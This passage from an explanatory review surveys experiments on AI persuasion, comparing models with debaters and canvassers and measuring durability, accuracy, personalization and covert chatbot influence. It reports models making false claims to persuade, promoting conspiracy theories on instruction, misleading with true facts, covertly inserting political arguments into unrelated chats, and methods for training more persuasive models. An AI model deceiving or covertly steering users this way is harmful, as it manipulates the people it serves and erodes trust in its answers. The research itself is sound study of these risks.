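In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI replied almost at once with an average of 294 words. The second experiment therefore included an AI that had to match the debaters' speed and length. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply and averaged about 51 words.

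The models often did not follow instructions about length, so the researchers adjusted the target word count each day. The next target is (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p), where E is the average they wanted, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations completed. Suppose a model should average 51 words but has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words.

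The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it was slowed down and limited to short messages. The difference between the slowed AI and the debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6, while the unrestricted AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points. Since the researchers assigned participants at random, this is good evidence that speed and length caused the AI's lead over the best-prepared humans. It also counts against the idea that the models have deep psychological insight that people lack, which should have given them an edge in 51-word messages as well.

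Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they carry more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, true or false, and the slowed AI made about 12. The number of claims predicted the persuasive effect across all the groups of humans and AI systems, accounting for 89% of the differences. Participants also rated the slowed AI almost 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much it taught them, about twice the drop in their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood.

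Other results in the paper suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the debaters made about 3 claims per conversation before coaching and 4.6 afterwards. The slowed AI therefore made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, so the humans persuaded more per claim. Similarly, when the paper's analysis includes the slowed AI, humans did 1.4 points better than their number of claims would predict, although the interval from −0.1 to 3.0 just includes zero.

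This experiment also cannot separate the effect of length from that of speed, because the researchers changed both at once. A reply that arrives after a minute and a half may lose the reader's interest whatever it contains. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need to test one AI that writes long replies slowly and another that writes short ones instantly.

The humans also worked under restrictions. To keep AI-written text out of the conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would face neither restriction. Typing also limited the debaters to about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. An AI speaking aloud would have to keep to a pace the listener could follow, so much of its lead could disappear, though nobody has yet compared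 AI with champion debaters in speech.

The tie shows where the AI's advantage in text came from, but the advantage is still real, because a campaign using a chatbot would not make it wait 92 seconds to make the comparison fair.

### A pound for Save the Children

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

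In the revised version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The June version put these increases at 17.2 and 6.4 pence, and described the AI as nearly three times as effective. That ratio is unreliable because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence. The June estimate of the AI's lead over the canvassers was more certain, ranging from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

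Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. They rated it higher on all seven ways of encouraging donations that they were asked about, including appeals to emotion, although its instructions mentioned only one of them. The AI may have done all of these things better, but people who have just given money may also think more kindly of whoever asked for it, which would raise every rating.

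Linch objects that the paper overstates this result, because giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The participants didn't have the pound before the study, and keeping it would have made little difference to them. A street fundraiser has to stop people who are on their way somewhere, and often asks for a monthly payment. Still, the canvassers and the AI had the same easy task, and these canvassers had years of practice raising money for this charity.

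### Five to ten months later

Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants to answer the questions again in September 2026, about ten months after the typical conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after the typical one in the third. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, it no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

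The researchers had not planned this follow-up when they registered the experiments, and it did not measure when the effect faded. The timing matters because an effect that lasts two weeks could help a campaign that reaches people just before an election, but would be of little use to one trying to build lasting support for a higher pension age. The team also calls for future research on repeated conversations with a chatbot, which might sustain the effect or even increase it.

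### The argument over "superhuman"

People were calling AI persuasion superhuman before anyone had run these experiments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, said that AI had already reached human or even superhuman levels of persuasion in areas such as politics, marketing and public health. At that point "superhuman" could only mean better than the people or messages in those studies.

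The 2026 results gave the word more support. Clark (2026) covered them in *Import AI 462* under the title "Superpersuasion" and called them definitive, but noted that people could match an AI under artificial constraints. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best in the experiments. Tadepalli also calls the leading models superhuman "on paper", though he finds no sign of this in elections or influence operations. AISI, which helped run the experiments, limits the claim to changing people's views in short text conversations (*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, 2026).

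Linch gives a much lower estimate, using four levels of ability:

- the median person
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales
- the best people alive, or in living memory, at one form of persuasion, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person
- superhuman, meaning clearly better than those people in several important ways

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) accepts the experimental results and rates AI in experiments somewhere between expert and the best humans. For the world at large, Linch's best guess in October 2026 was that AI was still between the median person and the median professional. This second rating covers a much wider set of abilities, including building relationships, getting attention, founding movements and changing what people think everyone else believes.

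The main evidence for the lower rating is that the world has hardly changed. Linch argues that if AI were as good as professionals at most kinds of persuasion, people whose jobs depend on persuasion would have adopted it as eagerly as software engineers have. As far as Linch can tell, they use it about as much as other office workers.

This is reasonable but indirect evidence. Software engineers can run a program and see at once whether it works, while a sales department may need months to learn whether a chatbot is winning customers. Some firms may also worry about what a chatbot will promise in their name. Slow adoption could have any of these causes. Linch also admits to relying more on an overall impression than on the limited experimental evidence.

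Much of the disagreement about whether AI is more persuasive than people disappears once people specify the task. AI is more persuasive than every group of humans that researchers have tested, including world champions, in a typed conversation of about 15 minutes with a stranger who has agreed to take part. "Superhuman" is a fair description of AI at that narrow task. Nobody has compared AI with friends, doctors, priests or union organizers, whose influence rests on years of trust. People may do better face to face, as is usually assumed, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that weakens this assumption. One large study found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and another found that listening attentively and without judgment did not make people more persuasive over video.

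Hinton estimates that current AI systems are roughly as persuasive as humans. This estimate is too low for typed conversations, but about right or slightly too high on Linch's broader measure.

AI can also displace human persuaders without being better than them. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The difference is modest because reaching voters costs money with either method.

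### Whether there is a ceiling

A lead of 5 points would be more worrying if it could grow to 30. One reason to expect a limit is that extra claims bring diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion tracked the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points. If that pattern holds, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims in total, and the conversations already contain about 1,800 words of AI text. Most people would stop reading before they got through triple the claims, so even a clever persuader can gain only so much by adding more.

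Other limits on persuasion come from the listener, and a smarter model does not reduce them. Simon argues that getting people's attention is hard and changing a view they already hold is harder. People also forget, hear the other side and talk to their friends, and some of this presumably contributed to the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9.

But AI could become more persuasive even if the volume of its claims is limited. The coached debaters matched the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims, so a claim can evidently be more persuasive than the AI's usually are. A system that chose or phrased its claims as well as the debaters did, and still made 37 of them, might well beat today's models by several points without giving people more to read.

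People who think persuasion has a high ceiling also point to exceptional persuaders. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders win over listeners who thought they were immune. Each of them fails with most people, but perhaps almost everyone is susceptible to somebody. If so, a system that could imitate all of them, and work out which one would persuade a given listener, would be more persuasive than any human has been, even without new techniques. The weak point in this argument is that a cult leader's followers are a small, unusual minority who mostly came to him, often when they were lonely, and stayed for months. His success with them doesn't show that anyone could have recruited more typical people.

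The commercial models in these experiments also had only a prompt telling them how to persuade. As far as is publicly known, no developer had trained them on whether real people changed their minds. The forum post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* argues that the leading models are not yet superhuman persuaders, but that a company could make one by training it on a large population of real users, for instance to sell products through affiliate links. Training on simulated users is cheaper, but a model may learn tricks that work only on the simulation. Training on real people is slow and expensive for most researchers, but much less so for a company whose product already talks to millions of customers and records what they buy.

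AISI likewise expects persuasive ability to grow mainly through better post-training rather than larger models. Under AISI's policy, Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with how much each person's views changed to train a more persuasive model.

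## What makes a model persuasive, and what happens to accuracy

The coached debaters tied with an AI held to their pace, which suggested that AI wins typed arguments by supplying more information. But chatbots differ from people in other ways that might matter. They stay polite, may seem impartial, and can fit each reply to what someone has just typed. Researchers can test each of these features by changing it while keeping the rest of the conversation the same, then checking whether the chatbot becomes less persuasive.

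Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, randomly assigned 1,290 Americans who believed conspiracy theories to different versions of a debunking conversation with a chatbot. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale in the standard version, 11.6 when the chatbot was told to inform people without trying to persuade them, 11.9 when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and 9.1 when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Only an instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument clearly weakened the effect. The chatbot then used stories, analogies and appeals to think of the victims, and belief fell by just 3.8 points.

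A second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether a back-and-forth conversation was necessary. A single AI message written to answer each person's stated reasons kept about 79% of the effect, though the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 101%.

Politeness and apparent impartiality could still contribute something. Most versions in the first experiment had only about 130 participants, so the experiment could reliably detect a drop in persuasion only if more than half the effect disappeared. People who trusted AI more were also persuaded somewhat more. In data pooled from three experiments, each step up a seven-point trust scale went with a further 2.1 points of persuasion, but people with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points. The no-evidence instruction removed facts, sources and logic together, so the experiment can't show which of them persuaded people.

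### Size, training and instructions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. The levers study involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, even though participants could have collected their fee after two exchanges.

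Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it received information about the participant, so one conversation could help answer several questions. To measure an instruction's effect, for example, they compared conversations that used it with conversations that used a plain instruction, across all the models. The table gives their main estimates in points on a 0–100 scale.

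| Change | Added effect | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | +2.9 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | +3.6 | 6.9 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | 8.6 |
| Picking replies with a scoring model, open models | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| Picking replies with a scoring model, commercial models | +0.6 | 9.8 |
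| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 | 8.5 |

The 41% and 52% mentioned earlier come from the first two rows, though 2.94 points on a base of 6.1 is closer to 48%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

The gain from computing power (1.59 points for each tenfold increase) is an average across 17 models of very different sizes. It was 1.83 points among open models, which anyone can download and which the researchers had trained to converse in the same way. Commercial models showed no reliable gain, with an estimate of 0.32 points and a range from −1.2 to 1.9. Each developer trains its models differently, which could hide an effect of size, and outsiders had to estimate the models' sizes because the companies don't publish them.

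The two versions of GPT-4o show how much those differences in training can matter. Outside estimates suggest that both took the same computing power to build, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues would expect a hundredfold increase in computing power to add 3.2 points. They attribute the difference between the two versions to OpenAI's post-training, though only OpenAI knows exactly what it changed.

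The researchers also tried post-training of their own. They trained a scoring model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a given reply would move the person reading it. At each turn the chatbot drafted several replies, and the participant saw only the one the scoring model ranked highest. This improved the replies without changing the chatbot itself. A small open model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

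This result matters for who could use persuasive AI, because a small model can run on a laptop, where any safeguards that OpenAI or Google builds into its own products don't apply.

Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Some of those conversations probably went well because the participant was easy to persuade, so the chatbot's messages in them may have had little worth copying.

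The eight sets of instructions drew on well-known theories of persuasion. The plainest told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to give facts and evidence, tell stories, point out that similar people agreed, appeal to the listener's moral values, or use the techniques of parliamentary debate. Another called for deep canvassing, or drawing out someone's own views at length before offering any arguments. The last described all these methods and let the model choose. Giving facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction, a 27% improvement. The second-best approach beat the plain instruction by 1.4 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. Canvassers developed deep canvassing for doorstep conversations, and in nine minutes of typing, drawing out someone's views may leave little time for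 arguments.

### Counting claims

Because facts had proved persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. Instructions that produced more claims tended to produce more persuasion. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

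Suppose the chatbot in the invented road-charge study makes 6 claims per conversation and has an effect of 8 points. The researcher then rewrites its instructions, and it makes 16 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, the estimate predicts a gain of 10 × 0.30 = 3 points, for a total of 11. The ends of the interval give totals of 10.3 and 11.8.

The estimate of 0.30 points per claim comes from comparing averages for whole sets of instructions, so it doesn't apply to any particular claim. Irrelevant facts, for example, would presumably persuade nobody. The researchers compared sets of instructions because, within a single conversation, a participant who keeps objecting will hear more claims than one who agrees at once, which could make claims look useless or even harmful to persuasion. Randomly assigning the instructions avoids that problem. But an instruction to use facts also changes a conversation's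 tone and structure and how confident the chatbot sounds, and any of these could explain part of the effect. The correlation between claims and persuasion was also very uncertain because there were only eight sets of instructions. The estimate was 0.77, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

*Just the Facts* includes a more direct test. One version of its chatbot was told to keep replies short, which cut the number of claims per conversation from 26.2 to 17.7. At 0.30 points per claim, the short version should have been about 2.6 points less effective, but it was 2.7 points more effective, with a range from 1.5 less to 6.9 more. If extra claims bring diminishing returns, as they did in the comparison with human experts, the predicted loss is only about 1.5 points, at the edge of that range. The shorter replies kept most of the evidence and dropped much of the friendly talk.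 Costello and colleagues suggest that finding the right piece of evidence for the person may matter more than the amount. That would make sense for conspiracy theories, where a believer often has one or two particular reasons that a chatbot can answer, whereas someone weighing up the state pension may have no single reason to answer.

### Newer models

The levers study ended in May 2025, and later experiments complicate its findings. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 Americans. The issues were a $15 federal minimum wage and cheaper in-state college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. They measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so their results can't be compared with average shifts on a 0–100 scale.

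On the minimum wage, where their November 2025 estimates are most precise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised that share by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 is uncertain. In an August 2025 experiment with mostly older models, Claude also ranked first, and Grok ranked last on most measures.

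Chen, Kalla and Le reused the exact facts-and-evidence instruction from the levers study, and it did not make the models more persuasive overall. It made OpenAI's models less persuasive, cutting GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive with it, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people's views shifted. Views shifted most when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as phone their state representative, and least when it argued with them. The researchers acknowledge that the shifts may have led to the strategies, rather than the other way around. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone it has already persuaded, and more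 likely to argue with someone it hasn't.

These results don't overturn the levers study, which covered hundreds of issues while they covered two. But they limit the "use more facts" finding to certain models under certain instructions, so anyone who wants to know how persuasive a new model is will have to test it. The number of claims is also changing. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a newer model made 2.01 checkable claims per message, about 2.9 times the average in the levers study. Nobody has run the two models side by side, so the cause of that increase is uncertain.

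The evidence on training is also mixed. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. A small model trained on conspiracy websites shifted opinions by 0.10 on the study's scale. After further training on persuasive arguments, the shift was 0.18, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. A last stage, in which the model learned to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, made no detectable difference. This is almost the reverse of the levers study, where imitation had no effect and a method based on comparing replies worked.

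The results may disagree because of the model's starting point. A model just trained on conspiracy websites probably writes like them, so some of its later gain in persuasiveness may have been recovery of lost ability. No participants read texts by the original model, so it is unclear whether the training made it more persuasive than it was at first. The last stage of training also reused data from the stage before, so the model may have had little left to learn from it. Oddly, GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, contrary to most experiments with that model. The researchers also did not preregister their plans, so the levers study remains the better evidence.

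### The cost in accuracy

A chatbot told to supply facts may supply false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web access to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The model scored 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

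Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy by 14 points in one experiment and 10 in another. The newer GPT-4o was about 13 points less accurate than the older one. Picking replies with the scoring model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitating earlier conversations, which had not made those models more persuasive, raised their accuracy by 4.9 points.

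To see what someone could achieve by combining everything, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose settings looked most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had started out disagreeing. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, or about seven inaccurate claims. Across the whole study, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

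The false claims may themselves have persuaded people, since a chatbot that is free to invent statistics can always produce one that suits its argument. In that case, persuasion and honesty would be in direct conflict. But the inaccuracy could also be a by-product. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model under pressure to keep producing claims eventually runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker ones. The extra claims would then increase both persuasion and errors, without the errors themselves convincing anyone.

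Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether made-up information makes a model more persuasive by telling one large open model to use it. The model's persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the conditions in the study, inaccurate claims also added no persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

Both results favor the by-product explanation, but the experiment was a weak test of it. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. That is half an extra inaccurate claim in a conversation with 20 claims, probably too few to change many minds. The experiment also used ordinary political questions, which usually have enough true facts to support either side.

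### Arguing for something false

Conspiracy theories are a harder test because the facts mostly contradict them. Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue for or against such theories, and allowed them to lie in most of the experiments. GPT-4o with OpenAI's standard safeguards raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when arguing against one. When it argued for a theory, 23% of its relevant factual claims were false. Yet participants rated that chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the chatbot that told them the truth.

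In the next experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It remained about as good at debunking the theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points. But when it promoted them, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, nearly two thirds less than before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was asked to promote a theory, GPT-4o didn't do so, and often it argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it had been.

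So falsehood seems to help when a case is hard to make honestly. A chatbot arguing for a higher pension age can replace an invented figure with a real one and lose little persuasiveness, while one arguing that the Moon landing was a hoax can't. The instruction may also have made GPT-4o more hesitant in general, but that should have weakened its debunking as well.

Requiring accurate claims doesn't fully protect people, because a model can mislead them with true ones, which is called paltering. For instance, a chatbot could correctly say that NASA no longer has the original tapes of the first Moon walk without mentioning that recordings of the broadcast survive. A fact-checker checking each claim would find nothing wrong. When ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracies, belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate.

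A final experiment compared four newer models, again allowing them to invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers told the models to argue for a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Argued for it as instructed | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

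Claude's rate of false claims was less than half of Gemini's, but Claude raised belief at least as much. So even when a model argues for a bad cause, making more false claims doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

GPT-5.2 is a separate case because it mostly disobeyed and argued against the theory. Its behavior reflects what it is willing to do and is little evidence of how persuasive it could be. Willingness also varies with the subject. Kowal, Timm and colleagues, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to promote things like radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro went along with nearly any request. A developer can therefore make a model much less dangerous as a persuader without reducing its ability to persuade.

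### What a Facebook page would add

Personal data seems to have little to do with why AI beats people in typed arguments, although Hinton's Facebook example suggests that AI is especially good at exploiting such data. The levers study tested three ways of using it. In the simplest, the chatbot received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. The other two built the same information, along with nine further facts such as age, gender and party, into the model's training or into the scoring of its replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than a point.

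Some earlier studies found larger effects. *Successive Training Stages* cites work by Matz and colleagues with 1,788 participants, in which personalized messages from ChatGPT were significantly more influential than generic ones. It also cites debates run by Salvi and colleagues. Their comparison between GPT-4 with personal information and humans without it can't show how much the information contributed, because the persuader also differed. The texts in *Successive Training Stages* were personalized too, including GPT-4's, which did no better than a neutral text.

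Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the comparison group. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) mentions research in which people rated political advertisements that matched their personality as more persuasive than ones that didn't. An extrovert may well prefer an advertisement written for extroverts to one written for introverts, but a good advertisement written for everybody might persuade them just as well. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a series of experiments in which personalization looked like the most effective strategy, but only the fourth included a control group that got no personalized answers. Without such a group, researchers can't tell whether the personal details helped or the messages were good anyway.

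Results also depend on what researchers measure. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that changing a chatbot's personality or emotional language in conversations about charity affected how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on their donations. A message that mentions your job and hometown may feel more persuasive than it is.

Single messages may also gain more from personal data than conversations do. A leaflet can be tailored to a voter only from a profile, but a chatbot without one can still learn during the conversation that she is worried about her mother's care home, and respond to that. The 0.43 points are what a profile adds on top of what the participant says.

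None of these studies gave the AI as much personal information as a real Facebook page contains. They also mostly measured opinions on public questions, where knowing someone's age and party may not suggest a better argument. Personal details, such as a grandson's name, are much more obviously useful to a swindler. A nine-minute chat with a stranger also doesn't test what a chatbot could learn by adapting to the same user for weeks.

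## Whether AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, by coming across it and paying it some attention, and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that research on chatbots has mostly measured acceptance. Survey experiments guarantee that people receive the message by assigning them a conversation. Outside these experiments, the average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average effect on those who do.

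In the invented road-charge study, the city's chatbot raised support by 8 points. If the city puts it on a public website, and 2% of residents have a proper conversation with it and respond as the participants did, average support across the city rises by 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 points. With 20% of residents, the rise would be 1.6 points. Improving the chatbot could not produce that rise with only 2% of residents, because it would have to raise their support by 80 points, and they start at 40 on a scale that ends at 100.

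### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service to test both steps together. It looked and worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. Participants could bring a summary of their preferences from the AI they normally used. Everyone spent the first four weeks with an ordinary version, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

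- 1,422 people used a version with secret instructions to argue about universal basic income.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary version.
- 632 people kept the ordinary version too, but had one openly persuasive chat about basic income in the final survey.

The secret instructions told the chatbot to argue against the participant's earlier opinion on basic income. It was to add one or two sentences on the subject, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation gave it a natural opening by touching on something like jobs, taxes or automation. A woman who asked for help with a budget after losing her job might get the budget, followed by a remark that a regular payment from the state would soften such shocks. Another model looked for insertions that seemed forced, and the software removed any of these that came in a reply's last paragraph.

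The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the argument at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested money topics on the home page. By the end of the eight weeks, the share had reached 60%, which they estimate would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks. Even with these changes, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

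Opinions moved toward the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about zero to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single overt chat moved people by 0.36 standard deviations. On the yes-or-no version of one question, eight weeks of covert argument shifted answers by 1 point (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), compared with the 21-point shift from the overt chat mentioned earlier. Weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear sign of one building up.

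### Why rarity can't explain the gap

Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw the argument, so perhaps the message worked as well as an overt chat but reached too few of them. Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation arguing the assigned side. If the whole effect came through those conversations, the effect on the people who had them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.067 (the published figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068). The table shows what would have happened if reach or persuasiveness had been different.

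| Case | Rise in share reached | Effect on those reached (SD) | Overall effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert argument, as measured | 51 points | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| Covert argument, if it reached everyone | 100 points | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Covert argument, if as persuasive as the overt chat | 51 points | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Overt chat, as measured | 100 points | 0.36 | 0.36 |

If limited reach were the whole explanation, the overall effect would have been 0.18, about five times what the researchers found. Limited reach accounts for a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold gap, and the weakness of the message accounts for a factor of about five. The estimate of 0.068 is rough, with a range from zero to 0.136, but even the top of that range is well below 0.36.

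The models themselves could persuade people. In a test before the launch, an overt chat about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The style of instruction also worked better when, during the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and had it quietly present a positive view to half of them. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

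A likelier explanation is that the covert remarks were short. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences naming basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Two sentences can't hold many facts, and someone who wants a budget has little reason to stop and think about them. Repeating the remark didn't clearly make it more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to mention basic income. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the bottom third 0.78, yet opinions moved no further in the top third. But this comparison is imprecise and could have missed a difference as large as the whole effect.

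Some of the gap also comes from the timing of the survey. People answered the questions minutes after the overt chat, but a covert remark might have come six weeks earlier. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation suited to the topic within 24 hours of the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, or two fifths of the overt effect. When the researchers included suitable conversations from the whole week before the survey, the estimate fell to 0.087. These groups depended on what people did during the experiment, so the comparison is no longer cleanly randomized, but forgetting probably explains a good part of the difference. The effect of the overt chat would presumably have faded too, but nobody knows how much, because the researchers canceled a planned second follow-up once they saw how small the covert effect was.

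### What users noticed

People in the stealth group rated the service 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and 0.12 higher on bias, than users of the ordinary version did. They trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages, but were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are small, but all participants earned $4 for every week in which they had ten conversations, which gave anyone tired of the service a reason to stay that ordinary customers don't have.

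A company that wanted more influence could have its chatbot argue at greater length or bring up politics more often, but people would be more likely to notice, as they did in 2025 when Grok began inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations. Velez and colleagues tested this trade-off by taking the opening messages of 437 covert conversations and generating new replies under the overt instructions. They scored the original and new replies with a model that predicts which answers users prefer. When the overt reply brought up basic income, the covert reply scored higher 80% of the time.

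### Limits in both directions

In some ways the experiment made covert persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose an issue that few people have firm views on and that comes up naturally when people talk about work or money. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The researchers also paid people to keep talking and added features that created opportunities for persuasion. A covert campaign about abortion, or for a candidate people already know well, would probably have less effect.

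Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers had not trained the models to persuade, although post-training can make a model considerably more persuasive. Participants had used this chatbot for only a month before the arguments began, whereas some people have used the same commercial one for years. They had also read a consent form that mentioned possible exposure to persuasive information, which may have put them on their guard. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters invited signed up, and participants were more politically engaged than the average voter. Politically engaged people tend to hold firmer opinions.

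The experiment also tested only one kind of influence, a remark added to a conversation about something else. A chatbot could instead slant its answer when a user asks about the issue itself.

### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

If a chatbot discusses politics only when users bring it up, its reach depends on how often they do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. About 0.01% were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for, or about one in 50 of the conversations about elections.

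Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found a similar pattern in earlier data, which Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Politics was the main subject of about half a percent of conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of political conversations rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later.

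These figures cover one company's chatbot, whose users may not resemble ChatGPT's. A small share of conversations can also involve many people. Free Systems compares this to Facebook, whose executives used to point out that political content was only about 6% of what users saw. Critics replied that 6% of something used by billions of people could still affect an election.

### The price of a conversation

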